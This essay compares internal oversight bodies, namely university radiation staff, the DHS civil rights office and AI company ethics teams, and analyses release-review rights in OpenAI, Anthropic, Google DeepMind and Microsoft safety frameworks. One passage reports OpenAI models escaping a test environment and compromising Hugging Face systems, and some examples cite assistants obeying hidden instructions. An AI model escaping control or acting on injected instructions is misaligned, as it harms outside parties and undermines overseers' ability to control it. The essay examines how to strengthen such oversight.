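The biosafety officers kept the expert work for themselves. They reviewed research plans and read the scientific journals, but they usually visited a laboratory only for its annual inspection and training. Contractors, other departments and the researchers handled the waste, the supplies and the spills. The health physicists handled these tasks themselves for radioactive materials, and they visited each laboratory at least every two weeks. Huising calls such chores "scut work", a hospital term for menial tasks that don't require the expertise of the person who does them.

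Researchers grumbled about both groups. One professor introduced a health physicist to his laboratory as a man who was there to tell them "about some bullshit". But researchers complained to managers only about the biosafety officers. Eastern was then trying to move responsibility for safety from its specialists to the academic departments, and both groups quietly resisted. Managers used the complaints to intervene in the biosafety officers' work and made them write down their procedures so that other people could take over, while the health physicists kept control of their own work.

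Huising attributes the difference to what the health physicists could do because they were in the laboratories so often. They knew which ones were under pressure to publish and needed more frequent visits. They corrected small mistakes on the spot, while a biosafety officer who found a six-pack of beer in a laboratory fridge went straight to the professor in charge. They also did favours. At one meeting, a biology department spent 70 minutes learning that it would have to hire outside specialists to move its chemical and biological materials. A health physicist then offered to check, pack and move everything radioactive himself if the researchers stopped using it two days beforehand. His part of the meeting took about five minutes, and a professor who attended supported his work from then on.

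An AI evaluator could similarly write part of the fix herself, or repair test software that the product group hasn't had time to maintain. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend that ethics teams have their own engineers, because product groups are easier to persuade when the ethics team can work more independently. Doing too much is risky, however. Some product groups in Ali and colleagues' study treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all the work, even though only the product groups understood the model well enough to do it.

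The comparison also has limits. The health physicists had licences and regulations behind them, which most AI ethics staff did not. Menial work may have helped them use that authority but may not be able to replace it. The university's founding safety staff had chosen the two approaches decades earlier to suit their own preferences and styles, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. Fewer complaints to managers also do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

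The health physicists' discretion could be dangerous at an AI developer. One of them said that if you fix a problem in the laboratory, nobody complains, "there is no record" and no one outside knows. That earns trust, and it may suit minor lapses such as a coffee cup in the wrong bin. But if an evaluator quietly fixed the same serious fault in five products, the vice-president and the board would never learn that the company kept making the same mistake. The evaluator would also have an incentive to protect her good relations with the product groups, which is one way capture begins.

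### Whether small wins last

The main objection to relying on persuasion is that staff end up asking only for what the business already wants. The usual reply is that they have to start somewhere, and that small successes can become permanent procedures. Rakova and colleagues borrow the term "tempered radicals" for employees who change a company through small, persistent steps.

Ahlawat and colleagues describe release reviews that began as optional, when ethics staff had to go around "banging on virtual doors" to get product groups to take part. The staff improved the reviews as they went, and the reviews later became compulsory with support from company leaders. At one company, product groups came to see the ethics review as just another step, like the reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. Because they knew it was coming, they had to think about possible harms earlier. Staff could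 also test a new method on a minor product and then build it into software that the whole company used. An automatic measure like that may well remain in use after the person who designed it leaves.

But this is stronger evidence that small wins improve access and measurement than that they lead to fixes. The scientist who was told that their findings didn't matter worked at a company that already had a release procedure. A procedure may also be limited by the argument used to justify it. If a company adopts a review to reduce its legal risk, the review's questions will mostly be about legal risk. Ahlawat and colleagues cite as a warning the legal scholar Ari Waldman's finding that companies' privacy staff were so constrained that their work ended up serving corporate surveillance.

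Small wins also need time, which many teams did not have. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants lost their jobs shortly before or after their interviews, and one said that the work of such teams could be "wiped out overnight". None of the three studies followed the same teams for several years, so they can't show how many small wins lasted. Deng and colleagues, whose review covers research up to August 2025, call for more studies that follow companies over time and observe the work directly.

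The practitioners mostly wanted to depend less on persuasion. When Rakova and colleagues asked them to describe an ideal future, most imagined required reviews before the release of new features. Others wanted product groups to have targets for responsible AI, and performance reviews that gave people credit for the work. Rakova and colleagues then presented their early findings at a machine learning conference workshop, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system, with no other consideration able to override the veto. One mistaken person could then stop a useful product. Support for the idea is not surprising, because the participants had chosen to attend out of concern for responsible AI.

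### Staff who test the most advanced models

More recent interview research has looked at other groups. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) examines, among other things, what personal incentives product managers saw for using generative AI responsibly. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) covers practitioners in a small, specialised field connected with exploitation. There seems to be little similar research on the people who test the most advanced models for catastrophic risks, so it is uncertain how far the older findings apply to them.

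At least some oversight staff have to rely on persuasion. Under OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an internal safety advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release.

An evaluator who finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon can't easily call this a product defect, since ordinary customers would never notice it. Waiting for a crisis to make her case would defeat the purpose of testing. She can still appeal to the law, and to her company's published safety framework if it says what the company will do about such a result. She therefore depends more on how precisely that commitment is worded than on how well she gets along with the product manager.

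## The civil rights office at the US Department of Homeland Security

Executives can rewrite a company's safety framework when it becomes inconvenient, so an evaluator who relies on one might prefer legal backing. The civil rights office at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had several laws behind it. Its staff spent more than twenty years trying to influence people they could not command. On 21 March 2025, the department told nearly all of the office's staff that it was abolishing their jobs.

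Congress created the office in 2002, in the law that merged 22 agencies into DHS. Civil liberties groups had pressed for it, according to the Center for American Progress' *Building Meaningful Civil Rights and Liberties Oversight at the DHS* (2019). Most DHS employees work for largely autonomous agencies, such as Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The office belonged to the small headquarters that coordinates these agencies. By early 2025 it had about 150 staff, or about one for every 1,700 DHS employees. The department had more than 260,000 employees, according to Democracy Forward's *RFK v. DHS complaint* (2025), part of a lawsuit over the office's closure.

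Two law professors have studied the office closely. Schlanger ran it from 2010 to 2012, so she had some reason to think well of it. Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, compared it with two other bodies that protect rights within the US government. Sinnar, a former civil rights lawyer, interviewed more than forty people and was less hopeful than Schlanger about what such an office could achieve.

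### What the office could insist on

A 2007 law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, who heads the department, to give the office access to whatever documents and staff the office considers necessary. Many of the AI ethics staff in the interview studies had no legal right to information and depended on product groups' goodwill. But the office could not issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for evidence, so it needed the Secretary to step in if an agency refused to cooperate.

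Schlanger lists nine tools, most of which let the office give its views but didn't oblige anyone to accept them. One was a seat in the working groups where officials from different agencies drafted policy. Staff could hear about a plan early and point out a problem while it was still easy to fix, but they could not make the group adopt their solution or stop colleagues from settling the matter elsewhere.

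Clearance was a stronger power, because the department needs the approval of an office that holds it before issuing a document. A refusal usually holds the document up until a more senior official settles the dispute. In April 2009, the department's intelligence staff were preparing a report on right-wing extremism, and the civil rights office objected to some of the wording. The intelligence staff issued the report anyway, and it caused a political uproar, partly because it suggested that extremists might recruit returning soldiers. The department then gave the civil rights office a formal part in clearing such reports, so the intelligence staff had to resolve its objections or take them to their superiors.

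Project 2025, a conservative policy programme for the next Republican administration, sought to weaken the office. It proposed in *Office of Legislative Affairs (OLA); Public Affairs (OPA); Partnership and Engagement (OPE)* that the office stop reviewing intelligence reports and that more than 50 working groups be disbanded.

The office was legally required to review complaints about abuse and racial profiling by DHS employees. In the 2023 fiscal year it received hundreds of complaints and carried out hundreds of investigations, on subjects including sexual assault in detention centres and the Border Patrol's collection of DNA samples. An investigation could end in a memorandum of recommendations, which the agency could accept or reject. A DHS page, *Civil Rights and Civil Liberties*, summarises several replies from Customs and Border Protection (CBP). CBP accepted 17 recommendations on vehicle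 pursuits in full and four in part. It also accepted all three recommendations on its use-of-force review boards and the only one on agents' handling of a detainee's mobility device.

Full acceptance of 21 out of 25 recommendations is a high rate, but it covers only three of the office's many memoranda, and it doesn't show that Border Patrol drivers changed how they chased cars. As with the AI ethics teams, the high rate may also mean that the office had learned to make recommendations that would be accepted.

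The office offered agencies training and technical advice, such as teaching agents how to deal with a deaf traveller or helping to draft a rule. Accepting this help was almost entirely voluntary. The work probably earned the office some goodwill, as the health physicists' favours did in Huising's study, but it also took up time that staff could have spent on agencies that didn't want to hear from them.

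The office also had to report quarterly to congressional committees, in unclassified form as far as possible, and to tell the public what it was doing. No agency could excuse it from this duty, but it did not fully control what it published. Sinnar found that both its reports and its testimony to Congress went through the department's internal clearance, and that the testimony sometimes needed White House review as well.

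Two heads of the office gave different accounts of the agencies' role in its reports. Megan Mack, who led the office in 2014, told Sinnar that it sent drafts of its impact assessments, which examine how a policy affects people's rights, to the agencies concerned. In recent years, she said, the office and those agencies had reached consensus before a report went for further clearance. Schlanger said that in her time she circulated drafts for comment and wanted the agencies to accept her recommendations, but she regarded this as coordination rather than asking for clearance. If a report needs the consent of the agency it criticises, that agency can soften the report or delay it by replying slowly.

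### Four disputes and how they ended

Schlanger's article examines four controversies in detail. They concerned information about the Occupy protest movement, searches of laptops at the border, Border Patrol agents who interpreted for local police, and how long a counterterrorism agency could keep personal data. The office's side clearly prevailed in only one of them, with a lot of outside help.

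Police officers in places such as Washington State sometimes called the Border Patrol to interpret when they stopped someone who spoke only Spanish. The agents could also ask about the person's immigration status, so a traffic stop or a call for help could end in deportation. An immigrant rights group in the state filed a formal complaint. Civil rights officials at the Department of Agriculture separately found that the Forest Service had discriminated by using Border Patrol agents as interpreters. In late 2012, CBP's deputy commissioner told agents to refer requests to other interpreters if the police needed only language help.

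The change suited the civil rights office, whose job included ensuring access to services for people who speak little English. But it's hard to say how much the office contributed to it. Advocates and another federal department were pressing for the same thing, and the Border Patrol only had to stop doing a favour for local police, which mattered less to it than its main work.

The laptop case is harder to judge. Border officers could search a traveller's computer without any specific reason for suspicion. In August 2009 the department promised that the civil rights office would assess this policy within 120 days, but it did not publish a summary until more than three years later. The office concluded that requiring reasonable suspicion, a specific factual ground for a search, would harm operations without a matching benefit for civil liberties. The department released the full assessment,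 with parts blacked out, only after the American Civil Liberties Union requested it under freedom of information law.

The office's staff had endorsed the practice that civil liberties groups most wanted it to oppose. The office may have been captured by the agency, or it may have reviewed the practice honestly and concluded that the agency was right. Readers outside the department had little chance to tell which, because for months they had the conclusion without most of the reasoning. Readers will have the same difficulty with any oversight team that approves something controversial and publishes only its verdict.

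The office lost a dispute over sharing DHS data with the National Counterterrorism Center, which wanted copies of records on large numbers of ordinary people, such as travellers. Under the older rules, the centre generally had to delete information about Americans within 180 days if it found no link to terrorism. New guidelines in March 2012 allowed it to keep such information for up to five years. Schlanger and the department's chief privacy officer had both raised concerns, but officials above them heard the objections and still wanted the data.

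In October 2011, two years after the uproar over the 2009 extremism report, another part of DHS, a unit that protects infrastructure, compiled a report on the Occupy Wall Street movement. The press obtained it a few months later, and the department was again embarrassed by a report on a political movement. Both reports raised the same problem. DHS needs to know about events that might block a bridge or damage a building, but most people at a protest are exercising their constitutional rights.

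Vermeule, Jotwell's reviewer, expected such offices to help with neglect and much less with deliberate choices, and these outcomes broadly fit that view. A Border Patrol agent who interpreted for the police may never have considered why this frightened people away from calling for help, whereas the officials who wanted five years of data had considered the objection and rejected it.

### Keeping influence without losing commitment

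Schlanger argues that an office like this needs influence, meaning that colleagues listen to it, and commitment, meaning that its staff still care about the value Congress told them to protect. She says both are always under threat. *Beyond Intelligence Legalism* (2015) quotes a passage from *Infiltrate the NSA*, her essay on surveillance, that describes keeping both as walking a "tightrope".

Capture can result from ordinary working pressures, without bribes or threats. A lawyer in the office needs invitations to meetings, early copies of drafts and quick answers from agencies, and she gets these more easily if colleagues think she is helpful. So she drops a minor objection to save goodwill for a major one, and then does it again. After a few years of such choices, each reasonable on its own, she may sincerely believe that most objections are minor.

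The office's design added to this pull. Sinnar reports that its first strategic plan described its approach as "constructive" and stressed integration with the rest of the department. The official in charge of its policy advice reported to the department's general counsel, whose job is to defend what the department does. Sinnar also found that when rights offices challenged the government's reading of the law, they often lost to agencies' own lawyers or to the Justice Department. When Congress wrote duties for privacy and civil liberties officers in security agencies, it referred to "balance" between liberty and security, so an officer who gives way to security can correctly say that the law required her to weigh it.

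Sinnar's main example of capture is the office's work with American Muslims and Arabs. Dan Sutherland, who ran the office from 2003 to 2008, made contact with these communities a priority. They had good reason to worry about profiling and watchlists, and the meetings gave them a way to raise complaints. But the department also wanted their help against terrorism, and the office redirected some of its outreach towards that goal. This "mission drift", as Sinnar calls it, took time away from protecting rights. It also risked making people more suspicious of the office meant to protect them, since someone with a complaint about an airport search may stay away if she thinks the office is looking for extremists.

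This kind of capture is easy to miss because it can look like success. The office's colleagues valued its contacts in communities that distrusted the rest of the department, so the department gave it a larger role. Something similar could happen to an AI safety team if product managers began to value it mainly for reassuring large customers.

Schlanger's remedy is reinforcement from Congress, the White House, the courts, other agencies and private organisations. She argues that the office's influence and commitment both depend on it. If a congressional committee has asked about laptop searches, an agency can't easily ignore the office's questions on the subject. If civil rights groups read the office's reports and criticise the weak ones, staff who go along with everything risk losing those groups' respect.

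Vermeule compares the office's reports to outsiders with pulling a fire alarm. The threat of a report can be enough, since an agency that fears one will deal with the office's objection in advance. But someone outside has to be willing to act on the reports.

Sinnar thinks that this outside pressure produces most of the change, and would give the task of oversight to a different kind of body. She separates "internal advisors", such as the civil rights office, from "external reviewers", such as inspectors general, who investigate an agency with more independence and speak more freely to Congress and the public. In her view, advisers can make small improvements to a policy but rarely change one that senior officials want to keep. Reviewers can sometimes change such a policy by revealing what the agency is doing, so that politicians, judges and voters can press for change. She concedes that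 this is difficult, particularly where programmes are secret, and that the Justice Department's inspector general had complained of delays in getting information.

Her distinction also raises doubts about why such offices exist. Congress often created them in the same laws that gave security agencies more power, and Sinnar notes that promises of oversight helped to broaden support for those laws. A legislator who wanted the powers could vote for the office without ever reading its reports. Schlanger also allows for this possibility, saying that an office needs carefully prepared tools unless its purpose is "purely cosmetic".

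### The dismissals of March 2025

The second Trump administration wanted many more arrests and deportations, and DHS spokespeople said the civil rights office stood in the way. ProPublica's *They Don't Care About Civil Rights* quotes one who said that the office's staff had often acted as "internal adversaries" and slowed operations. The dismissals also covered two smaller offices, the ombudsmen for immigration services and immigration detention, and about 600 civil rights investigations stopped. *Denouncing into the Void* (Horan and Isacson, 2026) reports that the department planned to abolish all three offices or shrink them to their "absolutely irreducible minimum".

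Three non-profit organisations that relied on the offices sued in April 2025, arguing that the executive branch could not close what Congress had created and funded. Judge Ana Reyes held hearings in May, and her orders show how hard it is to defend an oversight office in court. Before deciding whether the closure was lawful, she had to consider whether the organisations were entitled to sue, had sued too early, and faced harm that a later ruling could not repair. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* also describes a dispute over whether the department was really trying to hire replacements. The government said the offices could advertise new posts, and the plaintiffs said they didn't have enough information to check.

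On 23 May, the judge declined to block the dismissal of more than 300 people across the three offices, but ordered the department to announce that the offices remained open and would continue their legal duties. DHS put notices on their web pages that evening. One of the plaintiffs celebrated the announcement in RFK Human Rights' *DHS Reverses Decision to Abolish Three Key Civil Rights Offices*. The dismissals still went ahead, and by February 2026 the civil rights office had fewer than 40 people, including contractors. Common Dreams' *Trump Admin Shutters DHS Watchdog Amid Rampant and Growing Detainee Abuse* quotes a former employee as saying in a court filing that the office could no longer conduct "meaningful investigations".

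In January 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court for a final ruling that the closures were illegal and a permanent order requiring that the offices' duties be performed. As of 30 June 2026, Public Citizen, one of the groups representing them, reported no decision on that request on its case page, *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*.

Congress, which had created the office, did not clearly defend it. A compromise spending bill in January 2026 would have cut the office's funding from $43 million to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Spending bill would solidify Trump cuts in DHS oversight* (2026). The bill would also have removed the detention ombudsman's separate funding. The ombudsman's office had already shrunk from more than 100 staff to five, and it began to wind down in May 2026. DHS blamed Congress for not funding it, but NPR's *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal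 detention oversight* (2026) points out that the spending law did not require the office to close.

Nobody yet knows how much the loss of these offices changed the treatment of detainees. Straight Arrow's *The office meant to investigate abuse in immigrant detention is gone* reports that 32 people died in immigration custody in 2025, the most in over two decades. But the number of people in detention had roughly doubled from its highest average under President Biden, and DHS attributes the deaths to that increase.

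### Had the office already failed?

Critics had called the office weak long before 2025. In 2019 the Center for American Progress said it should tell complainants more about their cases and be able to report independently to Congress. Reynolds and Shahzad (2023), in *Holding Homeland Security Accountable*, found weaknesses throughout the department's oversight and noted that the public would probably never see some inquiries because the department had started them as requests for advice. If these critics were right, the dismissals removed an office that had rarely stopped anything important.

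The department called the office's staff adversaries, which suggests that they did sometimes get in its way. Former staff and analysts told ProPublica that the office had deterred misconduct by immigration agents. But both sides had reasons to exaggerate, and an office can slow an operation down without making it fairer.

The other reading is that no internal office can survive leaders who want to be rid of it. *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026) offers some support for this, since stronger powers did not protect two other civil rights offices from the same administration. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which can take offenders to court, lost about 75% of its attorneys between January 2025 and spring 2026. The Education Department moved to lay off nearly half of its civil rights staff in one day.

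But "no internal office" is too strong. The DHS civil rights office had lasted through four presidencies, including Trump's first term, and the January 2026 bill would have given the department's inspector general an extra $20 million for detention oversight. The proposed funding doesn't show that the inspector general was effective, but it does suggest that a hostile leadership doesn't necessarily remove every watchdog, and that Congress may still support one while it cuts another.

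The closure is better evidence of what keeps an office open than of how well it worked. The earlier disputes suggest that the office had modest influence, and that it had the most when outsiders wanted the same change. Schlanger's theory predicts much of what followed. By 2025 the White House opposed the office and Congress was not reliably defending it, which left private organisations and the courts to defend it. They secured a notice on a web page and kept the legal question open, but they did not save most of the jobs.

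Similar legal protection might help a safety team at an AI developer, but courts work slowly. By the end of June 2026, the DHS lawsuit had run for 14 months without a final ruling. An evaluator with the same protection might not win her case until long after customers had started using the model she objected to.

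## Review, sign-off and veto in the release process

A company's own release rules can work faster than a court because they can hold a model back until someone settles a dispute over it. Their value to an evaluator depends on the rights they give her, which range from hearing about a launch to stopping it. A product group in a hurry can comply with most of these rules and still leave her with very little influence.

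### From notice to veto

Notice is the weakest right. The product manager must tell the evaluator that he plans to release the email assistant, but he can release it without her review or approval. Even this would have helped the ethics teams that couldn't find out what other groups at their companies were building. But if her tests take two weeks, hearing about the launch nine days ahead does her little good. A better rule would require him to tell her before his engineers start building.

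A company can also require testers to notify senior managers. Under Amazon's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the team that tests for critical capabilities must report any result above the threshold to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Under a rule like that, the vice-president would receive the testers' report as well as the product manager's slide.

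Consultation is slightly stronger. The product manager must ask for the evaluator's opinion, and if she answers in writing, he can't later claim that nobody warned him. But he can ask after the vice-president has decided, or ask only about the wording of the confirmation box.

If the company requires a review, the assistant can't launch until the evaluator has finished her tests and reported on them. This gives her time to test, and it gives the product manager, who now needs her report, a reason to give her a working copy. Her conclusions aren't binding, so the vice-president can still launch the assistant after reading that it obeyed hidden instructions in 31 of 400 trials.

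A company can weaken a required review by limiting what it covers. In April 2025, OpenAI moved the risk of overly persuasive models from its safety framework to its rules on model behavior and customer use. Those rules may deal with persuasion well, but the framework's required pre-launch review no longer has to consider it.

Deadlines can do similar damage, especially if silence counts as consent. Suppose the evaluator has five working days to object, and the assistant's release goes ahead if she doesn't. A product manager who gives her the logs on the first day has followed the rule, even if she needs eight days to read them. The company's records will then show a completed review with no objections.

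Conditional approval is sign-off on terms the evaluator sets. For example, she might approve an email assistant for release if it asks users before forwarding any email and obeys no more than 10 hidden instructions in 400 trials. This lets her ask for a fix without opposing the launch. The product manager may prefer it too, since he knows what he has to do.

The terms need careful wording. If the product manager may meet a condition "soon after launch", the evaluator can no longer enforce it by withholding sign-off. Even when the condition sets an exact number, the assistant can pass by luck. Suppose the repaired assistant still obeys hidden instructions 15 times in 400 on average. It has about a one in nine chance of obeying 10 or fewer in a single test. If the product manager can run the test five times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 45%. The evaluator should therefore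 run the test herself, or at least see every result.

If an evaluator can veto a launch, the product manager has to persuade a busy executive to let it continue, instead of the evaluator having to persuade the executive to stop it. This gives the evaluator a large advantage when the executive has little time and tends to leave things as they are. The advantage disappears if the veto is too easy to override, for example if a vice-president can do it with a one-line email. Overriding is harder if whoever does it must write down the reasons and send them to someone senior, such as a board committee.

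The product manager may also try to avoid the veto by calling the launch a "limited preview" and arguing that the veto covers only full releases. An evaluator is therefore in a much stronger position if she can decide whether a rule applies in doubtful cases.

Several groups at Rakova and colleagues' workshop wanted the strongest kind of veto, one that nobody can override, even a chief executive who is determined to launch. But executives who can't overrule an evaluator will probably pay close attention to whom they appoint. If they can replace the evaluator with someone more agreeable, they still control the veto.

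### Forty launches and 25 reviews

A right to review launches also depends on having enough reviewers. Suppose a company plans 40 launches a year, eight of which have a serious fault, and its safety team has time to review 25. Suppose also that a review finds a serious fault 80% of the time and that the product groups fix everything it finds. The last assumption is optimistic, since product groups in the interview studies often left known problems alone.

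If unreviewed launches go ahead and the team picks its 25 at random, it reviews on average five of the eight faulty launches and catches four. The other four reach customers, and three of those were never reviewed. If unreviewed launches wait instead, only one faulty launch reaches customers that year, but 15 launches are still waiting when the year ends, and 12 of them are harmless.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much a serious fault would cost. In the earlier example, a delay saved the company 10 million dollars if the product had a serious fault and cost it 5 million if the product was harmless. With those figures, delaying the 15 launches would save 30 million dollars and cost 60 million, so the company should go ahead with them. Delaying them would save money overall only if a serious fault cost more than 20 million dollars. A shopping assistant that sometimes recommends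 the wrong size would probably cost the company far less than that, while a model that could help someone attack a power grid could cost far more.

The company can choose which launches to review according to their risk. Suppose a short questionnaire separates 20 risky launches, which contain seven of the eight faults, from 20 minor ones. The team can review all the risky launches and five of the minor ones, and let the other 15 go ahead without review. On average, 2.2 faulty launches then reach customers and nobody waits. If the team instead reviewed all 40 in less depth and found 60% of faults rather than 80%, an average of 3.2 faulty launches would get through.

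| Rule | Launches waiting at the end of the year | Faulty launches that reach customers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed launches wait | 15 | 1 |
| Risky launches get reviews first, and the rest go ahead | 0 | 2.2 |
| Every launch gets a shorter review | 0 | 3.2 |
| The team picks 25 at random, and the rest go ahead | 0 | 4 |
| Product groups pick the 25, and the rest go ahead | 0 | 6.4 |

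The last row assumes that the product groups submit only two of the eight faulty launches. This can happen without dishonesty, because managers whose products are complicated and late will put off a review that managers with simple, finished products can easily fit in. If unreviewed launches go ahead, managers who delay lose nothing by waiting until the reviewers have no capacity left.

The default rule also determines who wants more reviewers. If launches go ahead without a review, the shortage hurts only customers and the safety team. If launches have to wait, it hurts product managers too. They may well ask the chief executive to hire more evaluators, but they may equally ask for shorter reviews or more exceptions. The backlog would grow from 15 launches after one year to 45 after three, so the company couldn't ignore the problem for long. Making launches wait works best if the review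 budget grows with the number of launches, and without that growth the company will probably end up allowing many exceptions.

### Stopping when nobody is sure

Default rules also apply when a team has looked at the evidence and still can't tell whether something is wrong. OpenAI adopted a strict rule of this kind for part of its research in 2026. In July, its models had escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its automated monitoring of how its models use software tools.

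The monitoring system sends alerts about likely breaches of critical security limits to safety, security and research staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't need proof that the model did something dangerous. At a company that treats silence as consent, by contrast, a launch goes ahead unless someone objects, even if testing is unfinished.

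OpenAI had a similar rule for training runs that did not yet meet its new security standards. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that however long the improvements take, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Researchers who want to restart their experiments therefore have a good reason to help with the security work.

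OpenAI estimated that monitoring under these rules added 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered, and the tighter security caused significant delays to research. The rules apply to training, testing and some internal use of models, where a pause may be easier to accept than missing a launch promised to customers. The 30-minute rule also relies on honest judgement under pressure. A tired researcher can avoid a pause by deciding too quickly that an alert is false, so somebody needs to check those decisions afterwards.

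OpenAI takes a similar approach to some test results. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, reports that the company has treated models as having a dangerous capability when it could not rule the capability out. It did this in August 2026 with Astra, which it thought might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because of that uncertainty. This rule makes an evaluator's job easier because she doesn't have to prove the danger before the company takes precautions.

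### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Published frameworks show which of these rights oversight staff formally have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the main advisory role to a Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders".

The group starts with a report on what a new model can do and decides whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" capability could create new ones. If the model has reached either threshold, a second report describes the safeguards against misuse and against harmful behaviour by the model itself. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release.

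OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, although the board can reverse it. The Safety Advisory Group has a right of review, but its refusal doesn't stop a release. The group has some control over its own scope, because it decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. The framework can also cover a powerful system that only OpenAI staff will use.

But the framework lets OpenAI's leaders make decisions without the group, and specifies that the group can't "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out the discussion. This is sensible when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, because the chief executive should be able to withdraw it without waiting for a committee. However, the clause applies to decisions in general, including decisions to launch. OpenAI could have limited it to emergencies, for which the framework already has a separate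 fast-track procedure.

The leaders also choose the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and need the leaders' approval to stay on. OpenAI says the aim is to combine experience with fresh perspectives, and new members may notice things that the old ones had stopped seeing. But a member who often objects has to consider whether she will be reappointed. Under the framework, the group should also make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That probably makes its advice easier to accept, though it may also discourage members from opposing a launch outright.

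Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level without further safeguards. This rule appears stronger, but the person who decides whether to launch can also decide that the risk is acceptable. For details of who makes release decisions, the document refers to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive or a designee accepts the remaining risk. The rule still has some force, because OpenAI must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong, which would leave a record if a chief executive dismissed a bad test result.

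OpenAI keeps a written record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, but outsiders might never see it. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. OpenAI has promised to publish test results and the reasons for major releases, but not whether the group agreed. Employees could therefore find out that the chief executive had overruled the group even if the published material didn't show it.

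OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, but still linked to the April 2025 version.

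OpenAI does not seem to have published a rewritten framework by November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. It had strengthened its controls considerably in the meantime, but its first Critical model arrived before the framework revision that it had expected to make first.

### Anthropic's officer and its outside trust

Anthropic once gave an individual executive a stronger role than OpenAI gives its advisory group. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving relevant decisions to train or release a model. The officer and the chief executive received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

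An officer whose approval a release requires comes close to having a veto, so the officer also needs oversight. Anthropic's staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer, and the company promised a way to bring complaints about the officer's own conduct to board members.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. An evaluator who wants a pause can no longer appeal to that commitment and has to convince the chief executive that the danger justifies one even if competitors carry on.

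Under the new policy, Anthropic uses documents called Risk Reports to explain its decisions to continue with development and release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company can use these reports to signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. That may be useful to governments, but it helps the evaluator less, because her company could agree with her about the danger and still launch.

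The board and the trust must approve a report, and so can refuse it, if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds when other developers' models are already available. This is a sensible extra check, because "someone else will do it anyway" is a convenient argument for a company that wants to launch. But the company needs this approval only if it uses that argument, not if its executives claim instead that their safeguards are good enough.

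OpenAI also allows for marginal risk. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must first confirm what the competitor has done and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions restrict OpenAI more than Anthropic's approval rule restricts Anthropic, but they don't require anyone outside the usual decision process to agree that OpenAI has met them.

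Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required an independent outside review only for a "highly capable" model, which GovAI calls a very high bar. Anthropic also had to judge that it had significantly redacted the report, so it could influence whether the review happened. Version 3.2, which Anthropic dates to 29 April 2026, reduced that problem by letting the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. It also required regular briefings for the trust, which would otherwise have had trouble knowing when to request a review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still includes a section on choosing outside reviewers and giving them access.

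### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the SaferAI scores

Google DeepMind's framework is much vaguer about who has which rights. It refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, so an outsider can't tell from that phrase who would hear an evaluator's objection or whether they could stop a release. Google may have clear internal rules, and its evaluators may know whom to call.

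Microsoft's framework describes the senior executives who own risks more clearly than the people who might object. It mentions a Chief Responsible AI Officer but does not clearly define the officer's responsibilities. The company's wider governance, including independent internal audit, also applies to the framework. Staff can report concerns anonymously, with protection against retaliation. This helps an employee who thinks someone has broken the rules, but an evaluator who disagrees with a launch that the rules permit needs a different procedure.

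These descriptions of Google DeepMind and Microsoft come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, which draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 20% on risk governance, which covers who decides, who challenges decisions and who audits them.

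| Company | Risk governance score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% |
| G42 | 38% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |

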